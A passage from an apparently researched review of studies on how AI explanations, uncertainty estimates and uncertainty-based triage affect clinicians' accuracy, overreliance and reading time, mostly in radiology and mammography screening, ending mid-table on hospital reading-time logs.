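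The evidence for higher accuracy is weaker than Holstein and colleagues suggest. They describe the overall gain of one percentage point as highly significant, with a t-value of 5.04. But the standardized difference is only 0.09, which, with 60 people in each group, would ordinarily give a t-value of about 0.5, far short of significance. They gave more weight to people whose results were more precise, and this seems to have made the sample look much larger than it was. By the same check, the 7-point gain on the photographs that favour people would not be significant either, but the fall in outright acceptance is large enough to remain convincing.

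The targeted bonus also made the work feel harder, raising participants' ratings on the NASA Task Load Index by 0.40 points. Each additional point was associated with about 1.1 fewer completed photographs, so the increase corresponds to about 0.44 fewer photographs, or about a quarter of the difference in output between this group and the one with ordinary pay. But participants gave these ratings after the task, so some may have reported a heavier load because they had noticed they were running out of time.

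Rewarding all independent work had a different side effect. People in that group often chose to work alone and then entered the AI's answer anyway, sometimes only to collect the bonus. They appeared to rely on the AI much less, but many had only added a step before giving the same answer. A hospital that counted how often its radiologists overrode or bypassed the AI could likewise overestimate how independently they work, because a radiologist who clicks through an additional screen has not necessarily looked at the image again.

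## Experiments that show explanations and uncertainty together

A screen can show an explanation and an uncertainty estimate at once, and their joint effect may differ from the sum of their separate effects. A heatmap might help a radiologist check a doubtful prediction, or a persuasive text might lead her to ignore the stated doubt. Senoner and colleagues varied only the heatmap and Lester and colleagues only the histogram, so neither experiment can distinguish these possibilities. That takes four groups of reviewers, one for each combination. In an invented example, three of the groups take these times per case:

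| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty estimate | 40 seconds | 36 seconds |
| Uncertainty estimate | 37 seconds | ? |

If the two savings add up, reviewers with both additions will take 33 seconds. If the additions replace each other, for instance because both draw attention to the same cases, they will take about 36. If the additions interfere, perhaps because people try to reconcile a convincing heatmap with a low confidence figure, they might take 42. The interaction separates these outcomes:

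interaction = (both − uncertainty only) − (explanation only − neither).

The interaction is 0 seconds if reviewers with both explanations and uncertainty estimates take 33 seconds per case, 3 if they take 36, and 9 if they take 42. A study that compared only reviewers who had both with reviewers who had neither could not measure this interaction. If reviewers with both took 36 seconds, the study would find a saving of 4 seconds per case but would not show that the explanation alone saves just as much.

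Interactions are also hard to measure because each is a difference between two differences, and each of those is estimated from only half of the participants. The standard error of an interaction is therefore twice that of the average effect of explanations in the same experiment, so detecting an interaction takes four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size.

### Medical students who saw all four combinations

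Khanna, Wang and colleagues, in *AI Transparency Paradox*, tested explanations and uncertainty estimates, separately and together, with 257 medical students in China in their fourth to sixth year. Each student diagnosed 15 patients from written cases, choosing from five possible diagnoses per case. They had advice from GPT-4o, which had been right 73.4% of the time in a pilot. The advice either named one diagnosis as if it were certain or spread probabilities over several. Half of the students also saw clinical reasons for the advice, such as symptoms that fit the diagnosis. About 64 students were assigned to each of the four combinations by drawing cards.

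It is unclear exactly what the probability groups saw. The paper gives the example "60% B, 30% A, 10% C", but the instructions to participants mention only "[one/two] suggested option(s)". If the students saw two candidates without percentages, the display was closer to a prediction set.

Students divided 100 percentage points among the five diagnoses before they saw the advice, and again afterwards. A quadratic scoring rule set their pay for each estimate, in yuan:

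payment = 2 − Σ(p − x)²,

where p is the probability given to a diagnosis and x is 1 for the correct diagnosis and 0 for the others. This rule rewards honesty. A student who believes that diagnosis B has a 60% chance, and the other four 10% each, can expect 1.40 yuan for saying so but only 1.20 for claiming to be certain of B.

The table shows the average probability that students gave to the correct diagnosis after seeing the advice. The last column combines the previous two columns using the AI's accuracy of 73.4%.

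| Advice shown | AI right | AI wrong | All cases (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 89.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| One diagnosis, explained | 95.6% | 7.3% | 72.1% |
| Probabilities | 85.7% | 18.2% | 67.7% |
| Probabilities, explained | 91.7% | 11.6% | 70.4% |

Whether the AI gave a single diagnosis or probabilities, explanations made students more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The AI was mostly right, so explanations raised average accuracy by about 4 points with single diagnoses and just under 3 with probabilities. Showing probabilities instead of a single diagnosis made students slightly less accurate when the AI was right and more accurate when it was wrong, which left average accuracy almost unchanged without explanations and slightly lower with them.

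Explanations and probabilities seem to interfere with each other when the AI is wrong. Without an explanation, students who saw probabilities gave the correct diagnosis 7.8 percentage points more often than students who saw a single diagnosis. With an explanation, the advantage was 4.3 points. Khanna and colleagues suggest that a convincing explanation resolves the ambiguity that would otherwise have made students cautious. But the 3.5-point difference between these advantages has a standard error of about 3 points, based on the published errors for the four groups, so the true difference could easily be zero or twice as large.

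The evidence is somewhat stronger for how much weight students gave the advice. The researchers worked out how accurate the AI would have to be to justify each student's change of mind. Suppose a student gives B a 40% chance and the AI then recommends B. By Bayes' rule, a student who thinks the AI is 73% accurate should raise that chance to about 88%. A student who raises it to 95% is treating the AI as if it were about 88% accurate.

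When the AI was wrong, students treated single diagnoses as 80.0% accurate without an explanation and 78.6% accurate with one. When the AI gave probabilities instead, the figures were 71.7% and 79.7%. Explanations raised reliance on wrong probabilities to about the level of reliance on a wrong single diagnosis. This interaction is borderline significant, and the draft gives two slightly different values for it. The researchers conclude that probabilities with explanations produced the most overreliance, but their figure for single diagnoses without explanations is slightly higher. Their calculation also assumes that the AI recommended a single diagnosis, so it fits the probability groups less well.

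Students who had the right answer before the AI gave them the wrong one most closely resemble reviewers who could catch an error. They had assigned the correct diagnosis 79.9% on average. After seeing the wrong advice, they assigned it 35.7% without an explanation and 21.3% with one, so most of the drop came from the advice itself. When the AI was right, explanations helped students who had started with a wrong diagnosis. They ended up assigning the correct diagnosis 88.4% with an explanation and 74.6% without one.

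The draft is undated and gives three different sizes for the main effect, though always in the same direction. In the abstract, explanations produced a gain of 4.3 points when the AI was right and a loss of 4.6 points when it was wrong. The corresponding figures are 6.3 and 4.9 in the main table, and 6.0 and 4.4 in the text. Two tables also give different accuracy rates for the probability advice, about 73% and 66%.

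Khanna and colleagues do not report how long students took, and their procedure made time savings unlikely. Every student worked out a diagnosis before seeing the advice, so an explanation could only add reading. The experiment provides a lot of evidence about accuracy and overreliance, but none about whether showing explanations and uncertainty together would make a reviewer faster.

### Gains that partly reflect overconfidence

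The average probability given to the correct diagnosis is a flawed measure of accuracy, because people can raise it by overstating their certainty. A student who knows no medicine, but knows that the AI is right 73.4% of the time, could give its suggestion 73.4% and divide the rest equally among the other diagnoses. She would then put an average of 56% on the correct diagnosis. If she instead claimed to be certain that the AI is right, her average would rise to 73%, although she would have learned nothing. Her expected pay would fall from 1.56 to 1.47 yuan, because the scoring rule penalises the exaggeration.

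The published averages make it possible to check how much this matters. The scoring rule is equivalent to

payment = 1 + 2 × (probability given to the correct diagnosis) − Σp²,

where Σp², the sum of the squared probabilities, is the draft's measure of confidence. It is 0.2 for someone who considers all five diagnoses equally likely and 1 for someone who is certain. Explanations raised it by 0.032 when the AI was right and by about 0.046 when it was wrong.

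With these averages, students would earn about 1.48 yuan per estimate without explanations and 1.51 with them. If confidence had stayed the same, the gain would have been 0.07 yuan instead of 0.03, so overconfidence cancelled about half of the benefit. Students with explanations also earned less than they would have by following a simple rule. The instructions said that the AI was more than 70% accurate. A student who always assigned a 70% probability to the AI's first suggestion and 7.5% to each other diagnosis would have averaged about 1.55 yuan without reading the case or the explanation.

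Overconfidence affects review effort too. A doctor who is 95% sure of a diagnosis is less likely than one who is 75% sure to order another test or ask a colleague. Skipping these steps saves time if the diagnosis is right but removes a chance to catch the error if it is wrong.

### Explanations only when the system is confident

An uncertainty estimate can also determine when people see an explanation. Khanna and colleagues recommend showing explanations only when the AI is confident. They estimate that showing them only above 85% confidence would raise average accuracy by 3.8 points, compared with 3.2 points for always showing them.

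Their averages don't lead to that result. If explanations add g points when the AI is right and cost h points when it is wrong, they help on average whenever the AI's accuracy exceeds

h / (g + h).

The main table's values of 6.3 and 4.9 give a threshold of 44%. The AI was more than 85% confident in 45% of cases, and it was right in 91% of those. It must have been right in about 59% of the rest, which is still well above the threshold. If explanations have the same effects in confident and doubtful cases, showing them only in the confident ones would give a gain of 2.4 points, compared with 3.3 for always showing them.

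The students' pay gives a better argument for showing explanations only when the AI is sure. Under the payment rule, which penalises overconfidence, explanations raised students' pay by 0.094 yuan when the AI was right and lowered it by 0.144 yuan when it was wrong. Explanations therefore raise pay on average only if the AI has more than about a 60% chance of being right. That is roughly its accuracy in the doubtful cases, so explaining those cases would achieve almost nothing. Leaving out those explanations would give equally good results with less than half the reading. If each explanation took 6.8 seconds, like the texts that Kayser and colleagues tested on chest X-rays, reviewers would spend 51 minutes per 1,000 cases on explanations instead of 113. None of these experiments tested this restricted display on people, and students might give an explanation more weight if they knew it appeared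 only when the AI was sure.

### Additions introduced one after another

When researchers have few specialists, they often show them all the same sequence of displays, each with more information than the last. Rezaeian and colleagues did this with 28 American clinicians, most of them radiologists, who judged ten breast ultrasound images at each of five stages. The first stage had no AI. The second showed only the AI's diagnosis, and later stages added information until the fifth showed a marked tumour with areas of high and low confidence. The AI was 81% accurate.

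*The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024), a companion paper on the same stages, adds results for accuracy and time. The table combines the two papers and shows changes from the stage with the AI's diagnosis alone. Asterisks mark differences with p < 0.05.

| | Probabilities | Probabilities and location | Location with confidence areas |
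|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand (five-point scale) | −0.04 | −0.18 | −0.11 |
| Stress (five-point scale) | +0.21 | +0.39* | +0.21 |
| Accuracy (percentage points) | +0.5 | −7.3* | −6.8* |
| Decision time | +21% | +3% | +55%* |

The percentages in the last row assume that the published figures are plain averages, since the paper doesn't state their unit.

The clinicians were more stressed and less accurate when they saw location information. They were also slower with the fullest display and found it harder to understand. Each result could have other causes, because everyone saw the stages in the same order. By the fourth display, they had already judged 40 images. Tiredness could have raised their stress and slowed them, while practice could have hidden some of the extra effort.

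The images may also explain the drop in accuracy. When location first appeared, the clinicians' agreement with the AI hardly changed, yet their accuracy fell by 7 points. This would happen if the AI made more mistakes on that stage's ten images.

The 0.39-point rise in stress (p = 0.015) is only weak evidence that location information in particular raises stress. It is the difference between the third display and the AI's diagnosis alone, so it includes any effect of the probabilities. Compared with the probability display, the rise is only 0.18 points, which could easily be due to chance. The 0.39-point rise was also one of six comparisons of stress and mental demand. If no display had any effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one of the six would have a p-value of 0.015 or lower about 9% of the time. Stress was low throughout, rising from 1.07 to 1.46.

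Rezaeian and colleagues also write that the most detailed display increased mental demand, but in their table the average rating for that display is 0.11 points lower than for the diagnosis alone. It is higher only than the rating at the stage just before, by 0.07 points, or two points in total across all 28 clinicians.

The sequence never included location without probabilities, so even with a random order it could not have shown whether the two interfere. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* (Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2022) has a similar gap. Four radiologists judged whether 200 mammogram findings in BI-RADS 4, the category for findings suspicious enough to need a biopsy, were benign or malignant. They first saw a neural network's heatmap, then its prediction and certainty as well, and could change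 their answer after each addition.

The radiologists were right 75.0% of the time without AI, 75.3% with the heatmap, and 77.8% with the heatmap, prediction and certainty. When they changed an answer because of the heatmap alone, the change was wrong 55% of the time. At that point they could see which parts of the image had influenced the network but not its prediction, so these errors aren't surprising. The prediction and certainty were shown together, so the later improvement could come from either one or from their combination with the heatmap.

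The network was right for about 73% of the findings, slightly less often than the radiologists, so simply copying it can't explain their improvement. They must have accepted its better suggestions more often than its worse ones. The certainty figure may have helped them choose, since all four radiologists said that it influenced their willingness to change an answer.

The evidence for the improvement is weaker than the published p-value of 0.045 suggests. The four radiologists improved by an average of 2.8 points, with a spread of 2.3 points between them. A test that compares each radiologist's score with their own earlier score would give a p-value of about 0.09. Jungmann and colleagues also tested the individual changes of answer and found a p-value of 0.009, but that test treats about 85 decisions by four people as independent.

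They report no reading times. Two of the radiologists felt more stressed when the prediction disagreed with their own finding. This burden comes from the AI's advice in general. A certainty figure could reduce it by making a disagreement easier to dismiss, or could increase it.

### The cost of doubtful cases

Rezaeian and colleagues also split the AI's predictions into low and high confidence, with the cutoff at 90%. Clinicians took about 50% longer to decide when confidence was low than when they saw no confidence figure (p = 0.009). They took about 5% less time when confidence was high, but that difference could easily be chance. Trust and agreement also fell when confidence was low.

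Taken at face value, these figures allow a rough estimate of the total workload. If a share u of images has low confidence, the average time falls only when

0.012 × (1 − u) > 0.131 × u,

where 0.012 and 0.131 are the published changes in decision time. The display then saves time only if u is below about 8%. A system that was unsure about one image in five would lengthen the work by roughly 6%. The extra time could still be worthwhile if it went into catching errors.

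However, clinicians may have slowed down because the images were difficult, not because of the confidence figure. An AI tends to be unsure about images that people also find difficult, so clinicians might have taken just as long without the figure. To separate the two effects, an experiment would need to show the same image with high confidence to some clinicians and low confidence to others.

The accuracy results appear to contain a printing error. Low confidence is listed as lowering accuracy by 8.7 points (p = 0.675) and high confidence by 1.5 points (p = 0.020). For both to be correct, the estimate for low confidence would have to be over 30 times less precise, yet the two estimates are about equally precise for trust, agreement and time. Swapping either the p-values or the coefficients makes the precision match almost exactly. If the p-values were swapped, accuracy fell when the AI was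 unsure, which would be natural if those images were harder. If the coefficients were swapped, accuracy fell when the AI was confident, which would fit the paper's claim that high confidence led to overreliance. Since either correction is possible, this row is not enough to support that claim.

Low confidence also made decisions feel harder in an experiment with loan applications. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, assigned 288 people online to one of six displays. One had no AI, and another had the AI's prediction, its confidence and its overall accuracy. The other four added an explanation to this information:

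- three similar applications
- a chart of how much each detail of the application had counted
- an if-then rule
- three altered versions of the application that would have changed the AI's decision (counterfactuals).

Each person practiced on eight applications, then decided on eight more and rated the difficulty on a seven-point scale. When the AI's confidence was high, people agreed with it more often and found the decisions easier. Counterfactuals were harder to understand than the other explanations, but they improved accuracy overall. When the AI was right, counterfactuals also made people rely on it more and find decisions easier. The chart of contributions, which Cau and Spano had expected to work best, did not improve accuracy.

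The lighter load at high confidence did not reflect better judgement. In the main session, the AI was right on two of the four applications with high confidence and three of the four with low confidence, so people who trusted its confidence were readier to follow its less accurate advice. The researchers had told participants that the AI was 83% accurate, but deliberately showed them cases where it was right only 62.5% of the time. Stated confidence can therefore reduce effort and increase reliance even when it is a poor guide to accuracy.

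The confidence figures were also hard to interpret. The researchers had calculated them from a measure of disagreement within the model and put them on a scale from 0 to 100, so participants who took them for probabilities would have misread them. Some were as low as 9%, which makes no sense as the chance of being right in a choice between accepting and rejecting, because the opposite answer would then be right 91% of the time.

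The experiment varied the level of confidence shown, but every display with AI included a confidence figure. It can therefore compare explanations at different levels of confidence, but it can't show whether adding a confidence figure to an explained prediction saves effort. As with the ultrasound images, the low-confidence applications may also have been harder to judge.

### Explaining why the system is unsure

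Most displays explain the prediction and give the uncertainty as a separate number. The reviewer learns that something may be wrong, but the explanation still supports the prediction. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026) explain the uncertainty instead.

Their method first compresses a patient's data into a small set of numbers, which the AI uses to make its prediction. A second network tries to rebuild the original data from those numbers. It does badly on data unlike the examples in its training, where the prediction is also more likely to be wrong. The method compares each original value with its rebuilt version and weights the difference by the value's importance to the prediction:

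uncertainty = Σ (importance × rebuilding error).

Because the total is a sum, each term shows how much one item contributed. In one example, the AI wrongly predicted lung cancer in a 71-year-old man with an uncertainty of 0.916. His smoking accounted for 0.48 of this and his sex for 0.24. An oncologist who saw the result said that a yes-or-no entry for smoking was not enough and that doctors needed to know how much he smoked.

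This could make further checks faster. As a hypothetical example, suppose stated uncertainty leads a reviewer to spend 60 seconds on an extra check in 5% of cases, an average of 3 seconds per case. If an explanation takes 10 seconds to read, appears only in those cases, and shortens the check to 20 seconds, the average falls to 1.5 seconds. The saving depends on whether the explanation points to something the reviewer can find out, such as whether the patient smokes. If the uncertainty comes from the patient being male, no further check can resolve it.

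Wang and colleagues tested the idea with five medical experts and nine images of blood cells. For each image, the experts saw the AI's prediction and its uncertainty score and said how much they agreed with the prediction. They then saw a map of the areas responsible for the uncertainty and said whether it had changed their confidence in the prediction. Six of the nine predictions were wrong, and before seeing the map, the experts agreed with these in 12 of 30 responses.

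The researchers take this as evidence that uncertainty scores alone don't prevent overreliance. But three of the six wrong predictions had low uncertainty, so their scores gave the experts no reason to doubt them. The study also had no group without scores, so it's unclear whether seeing the scores raised or lowered the number of errors the experts agreed with, if it had any effect.

After seeing the maps, the experts generally reported more confidence in correct predictions and less in wrong ones with high uncertainty. These changes were self-reported, and the researchers didn't measure new decisions or time. The effect was mixed for wrong predictions with low uncertainty. In four of the 15 responses, an expert became more confident in the wrong answer, each time because the areas on the map matched the expert's own reasons for doubt.

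## Simulations that use uncertainty to decide which cases people see

Every display described so far takes time to read. Routing, which Agarwal and colleagues preferred to showing radiologists the AI's probabilities, avoids that reading time. Most of the evidence on routing comes from simulations, in which researchers apply a rule to old cases with known outcomes and count the reviews and errors that would have followed.

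### A score and two thresholds

Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands published such a simulation in the journal *Radiology* in August 2025. According to *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, they used 41,469 screening mammograms taken between 2003 and 2018 from 15,522 women in Utrecht. Two radiologists had read each exam. Screening had found 332 cancers, and another 34 (interval cancers) were found between screening rounds.

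The AI gives each exam a malignancy score from 1 to 100 and an uncertainty estimate. The routing rule then works as follows:

- If the uncertainty is above its threshold, two radiologists read the exam, whatever its score.
- If the uncertainty is below its threshold and the malignancy score is above a second threshold, the AI recalls the woman for further tests.
- If both numbers are below their thresholds, the exam counts as normal and no radiologist sees it.

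For each old exam, the researchers had the AI's two numbers, the radiologists' decision, and a record of whether the woman turned out to have cancer. They could try out any pair of thresholds by using the AI's decision for confident exams and the radiologists' stored decision for the rest. In *AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy*, they searched half of the data for the pair that sent the fewest exams to radiologists while finding at least as many cancers as double reading and recalling no more women. They then tested this pair on the other half, because the pair that performs best out of many usually does so partly by luck.

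| Strategy | Exams radiologists read | Recalls per 1,000 | Cancers found per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double reading of every exam | 100% | 23.9 | 6.7 |
| AI decides every exam | 0% | 52.8 | similar |
| AI dismisses low scores, radiologists read the rest | 91.1% | similar | similar |
| AI decides only when confident | 61.9% | 23.7 | 6.6 |

The AI decided 38.1% of exams on its own, with almost no change in recalls or detected cancers. The press release's counts for double reading (332 of 41,469) give a detection rate of 8.0 per 1,000, but the published rate is 6.7, presumably because it uses a narrower definition of a detected cancer. This difference matters little for the comparison if the definition was the same for both strategies.

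Nearly all of the saving comes from exams that the AI dismissed. The AI alone made 19% of the recalls, or about 4.5 per 1,000 exams. Verboom notes that most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram, and suggests that radiologists could also review the AI's recalls. By the same arithmetic, this would only raise the share of exams that radiologists read from 61.9% to about 62.4%.

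### Entropy as a measure of doubt

The researchers tried eight uncertainty measures. Some measured how much the model's predictions varied across repeated runs with dropout, and others were calculated from the malignancy probability itself. Each used either the most suspicious region of the mammogram or all the suspicious regions. Three of the eight saved work without worsening the results, and the best was the entropy of the average malignancy probability for the most suspicious region.

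Entropy measures how evenly a probability is spread over the possible outcomes. With two outcomes, cancer and no cancer, and a probability p of cancer, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The uncertainty score reaches its maximum of 1 when p is 50%. It falls to 0.47 when p is 90% and to 0.08 when p is 99%. It is also 0.47 when p is 10%, because the formula gives a confident "no cancer" the same score as an equally confident "cancer". The routing rule therefore needs the malignancy score as well.

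Three cancers that the AI would have missed show roughly where the cutoff was. Two had entropies of 0.86 and 0.98, so the rule sent them to radiologists. The third had an entropy of 0.57, which counted as confident. If the researchers used the formula above, these values correspond to probabilities of about 28%, 42% and 14%, so the lower cutoff was between 14% and 28%, with a matching upper cutoff between 72% and 86%.

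With two outcomes, an entropy limit sends people the cases in a middle band of probabilities, for example 20% to 80%. Entropy adds no information to the probability the network gives a region, so it can't correct a network that is confidently wrong. If the network gives a cancer a probability of 1%, the entropy is low and no radiologist sees the exam. But entropy takes little computation, and *AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy* reports that the simpler measures separated reliable predictions from unreliable ones at least as well as the more computationally intensive measures. The AI's AUC was 0.96 on exams with confident predictions and 0.87 on exams with uncertain ones.

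### How the target affects the saving

The third strategy in the table doesn't use uncertainty and saves less than 9% of the reading, but part of its disadvantage may come from the target. A rule that only dismisses exams can't find cancers that double reading missed, so it can't make up for any cancer it dismisses. Verboom's rule can compensate for missed cancers because the AI also recalls some women on its own.

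Rules that only dismiss exams save much more reading if a screening programme accepts some missed cancers, so a saving is hard to judge without the number missed. In *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, a 2019 simulation, dismissing exams with scores of 1 or 2 out of 10 cut reading by 17% and missed 1% of the cancers. Dismissing scores up to 5 cut it by 47% and missed 7%, which would be about 47 cancers per 100,000 women at a detection rate of 6.7 per 1,000. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, describe a newer Norwegian simulation of 30,724 exams using tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography. It cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found.

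### Exams saved and minutes saved

Double reading of 1,000 exams takes 2,000 reads. If radiologists read only 62% of the exams, they need 1,240 reads, a reduction of 38%. The reduction in time is probably smaller, because exams that are easy for an AI tend to be quick for people too. If the rule removes a share a of the exams, and each of these takes r times as long to read as one of the others, then

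share of minutes saved = a·r / (a·r + 1 − a).

If the removed exams took half as long as the rest, removing them would save 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.62), or about 23% of the total time.

Verboom and colleagues did not measure reading time, but it was measured in a German screening programme that used software to tag some exams as normal. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on tagged exams and 67 seconds on the others. At that ratio, removing 38% of exams would save about 26% of the reading time. The saving for the Dutch exams could be different, because the German software selected exams in another way and the tag itself may have made radiologists read faster.

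Screen reading is also only part of a radiologist's job. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* puts reading time at 30 to 60 seconds per exam and concludes that halving the number of reads would have a low to moderate effect on radiologists' total workload at Norwegian breast centres. At that speed, the 760 reads saved per 1,000 women in the Dutch simulation would take 6 to 13 hours, or less if the removed exams are the quick ones.

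Extra recalls can use up the time saved on reading. For every 1,000 women, letting the AI decide every exam would save all 2,000 reads, or 17 to 33 hours. But it would also recall 29 more women, which would take 29 hours if each recall took an hour of staff time (an invented figure). Uncertainty routing avoids this problem in the simulation because its recall rate is almost the same as that of double reading.

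### Sending cases to whoever is more likely to be right

An AI's uncertainty indicates when it may be wrong, but not whether a person would do better. An earlier system, CoDoC, takes both into account. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues designed it to work with any existing diagnostic AI (*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, 2022 preprint; revised version published in *Nature Medicine*, 2023). It needs only the AI's score, the clinicians' decision and the true outcome for a set of past cases.

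From these cases, CoDoC estimates whether clinicians or the AI did better at each score. For scores that the AI would call normal, the comparison amounts to sending the case to clinicians if

λ × (share of all cancers that had this score and that clinicians caught) > (1 − λ) × (share of all healthy exams that had this score and that clinicians recalled).

The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much finding cancers matters relative to avoiding false alarms. For scores at which the AI would recall the patient, the benefit of asking clinicians is the false alarms they would clear, and the harm is the cancers they would miss.

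In an invented example with 200 cancers, 20,000 healthy exams and λ at 0.5, clinicians reading exams with scores from 30 to 40 caught 6 cancers (3% of all cancers) and recalled 100 healthy women (0.5% of all healthy exams), so CoDoC would send these exams to clinicians. Among exams with scores from 0 to 10, clinicians caught no cancers and recalled 60 healthy women, so CoDoC would leave these to the AI. CoDoC does not count reviewers' time, so it would send exams to clinicians even if the expected gain in accuracy were tiny. A hospital that mainly wanted to save effort could require a minimum gain.

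With few past cancers, one more or fewer can shift the boundaries considerably. CoDoC reduces this problem by smoothing the counts across neighbouring scores, which helped with an American dataset that had only 26 cancers for setting the rule. With large datasets, a plain search for the best thresholds did almost as well as CoDoC.

On mammograms from 25,856 British women, CoDoC reduced human reads from 2.1 to 0.7 per exam and recalls from 48 to 41 per 1,000, while finding about as many cancers as double reading. The abstract reports 25% fewer false positives, but the results show specificity rising from 96.1% to 96.9%, which implies a reduction of about 20%.

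The tuberculosis results show when routing is not worthwhile. Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC with five commercial AI systems on chest X-rays of 23,954 people in Dhaka. With three of the systems, it reduced false alarms but required a radiologist to read one in every three or four X-rays. With the other two, it brought no significant gain. The researchers then fitted the routing rule to the test answers, which gives an upper limit on what any rule based on the AI's score could achieve. Even this rule barely improved on either AI system alone. Those two systems were much more accurate than the radiologists, so sending radiologists the doubtful X-rays would only have added work.

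In *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, Konuk, Welch and colleagues found that certainty measures can make a combination of people and AI more accurate than either alone. The Dhaka results suggest that hospitals should check whether this holds for each product. On the Dutch mammograms where the AI was uncertain, radiologists found more of the cancers than the AI did at the same specificity. Their advantage was smaller than the AI's uncertainty alone would suggest because, according to AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, they too made more mistakes on those exams.

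### Reviewers may not repeat their old decisions

All of these simulations assume that radiologists would make the same decisions under routing as they did without it. Google DeepMind (2023), which helped develop CoDoC, describes the settings as hypothetical. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* makes the same point about its combinations of AI and physician decisions, and warns that trust and automation bias could change the results in practice.

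One reason to expect radiologists to perform differently is that cancer becomes more common among the remaining exams when the AI removes only low-risk ones. A rule that dismissed 60% of exams without missing a cancer would raise the cancer rate among the rest from 7 to 17.5 per 1,000. People miss fewer targets when targets are more common, so radiologists might find more cancers than the simulation predicts, but they might also recall more healthy women.

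Verboom's rule has a different effect, because it also removes confident positives. Cancers were about as common in the uncertain exams (8.6 per 1,000) as in the confident ones (9.8), so they would still be about as rare in the exams radiologists read. The rule would also remove many of the easy exams, both healthy and cancerous. Younger women with dense breasts, in which tumours are harder to see, were more likely to have uncertain exams. A worklist of uncertain exams could be more tiring per case, or slower to read, than the same exams scattered among easy ones.

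Knowing that the AI has withheld a prediction may also affect reviewers' decisions. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested clinicians with an AI that withheld predictions likely to mislead them. This partly protected the accuracy of their treatment decisions. But clinicians made significantly more false-negative errors when they knew the AI had withheld a prediction, possibly because they took the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

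In contrast, *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) found that people classifying wildlife data became significantly more accurate when they were told that the system had deferred but not what it had predicted. The two tasks are very different, so the results don't necessarily conflict, but in both cases people's accuracy depended on what they knew about the deferral. Hospitals can't avoid this effect by hiding the uncertainty, because under Verboom's rule, radiologists would know that the AI was unsure about any exam that appeared on their list.

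A system could also explain each deferral. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*, a 2026 survey, describes a design by Strong and colleagues in which a language model hands over uncertain cases along with the main reasons for and against a diagnosis. Reading this text takes time that routing was meant to save, though only for the cases that people review, and the text could persuade them of a wrong diagnosis.

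### Errors that reach nobody

If the AI is confident and wrong, routing removes the person who might have noticed the error. In the Dutch simulation, the rule would have missed one cancer that screening had found, an early-stage cancer in a 52-year-old woman. The first radiologist had also missed it, but the second caught it, and arbitration led to a recall.

One missed cancer is reassuring, but one case is too few to estimate the miss rate precisely. *TRUST* (2026), a proposed method for dismissing mammograms automatically, uses an exact binomial calculation to set an upper limit on the cancer rate among dismissed exams. If the one miss in the Dutch result occurred among the roughly 7,800 exams that the AI dismissed in the test half, the same kind of calculation gives a 95% upper limit of about 0.6 per 1,000 dismissed exams, or nearly five misses instead of one. That would be 0.23 missed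 cancers per 1,000 women screened, or about 3% of the cancers that double reading finds. This limit excludes cancers that the radiologists also missed.

Routing cases by uncertainty fails if a model makes too many confident errors. In *Incorporating Uncertainty in Learning to Defer Algorithms for Safe Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2021) could not use simple triage by uncertainty when predicting whether patients had other illnesses, because too many of the wrong diagnoses had high confidence. A method that learned when to defer, using uncertainty as one of its inputs, still improved the results.

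A safe threshold can also become unsafe when the equipment or the patients change, as happened when Chapagai and colleagues moved their chest X-ray network to another hospital. The Dutch exams all came from one screening unit and one make of mammography machine. Dvijotham and colleagues found that their mammography AI was less accurate on an American population it had not trained on, but that routing still helped once they set the rule with local cases. In one test, 40 such cases were enough.

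Setting the rule again is harder once routing is in use, because the simulation needs a radiologist's decision for every exam and the hospital no longer has one for the exams the AI is confident about. Having radiologists read a random sample of these exams would reveal few missed cancers. If they read 5%, and the AI missed one cancer in every 7,800 exams it dismissed, they would find roughly one missed cancer for every 400,000 women screened, or one for every 40,000 if the AI became ten times worse. Radiologists might well miss these cancers too, because they would be so rare. Hospitals could instead count interval cancers, but these can take up to two years to appear.

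### Prospective tests

In a prospective study, radiologists work under the routing rule, whereas a simulation reuses their past decisions. *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* (Allegretto) describes a prospective study from Córdoba, Spain, published in March 2026, in which an AI dismissed low-risk exams and cut the workload by 63.6%. That study routed exams by risk score, not by a separate uncertainty estimate. Verboom's group plans to test its own rule on 84,000 Dutch women, according to *Reducing Mammography Workload by Nearly 40 Percent?* (Hall, 2025). Such a study could also measure reading times, so that the calculation of minutes saved could use an observed ratio instead of an assumed one.

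## Trials and records from systems in daily use

Hospitals that use AI every day can time reviewers over months instead of minutes, with real patients and the usual interruptions. Their records show what changes when a department adopts a whole system, but rarely which part of the display caused the change, because hospitals seldom turn off one part and keep the rest.

### Reading times in hospital logs

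Shin and colleagues switched the AI's results on and off by month at their hospital from September to December 2021. Eleven radiologists, only one of them a chest specialist, read 18,680 X-rays in their normal work. They could see the software's scores and contour map in two of the months, and the image archive hid both in the other two. The table shows the estimated average reading times, with differences calculated before rounding.

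| X-rays | Seconds without AI | Seconds with AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 14.8 | 13.3 | −1.5 |
| Software found no abnormality | 13.1 | 10.8 | −2.2 |
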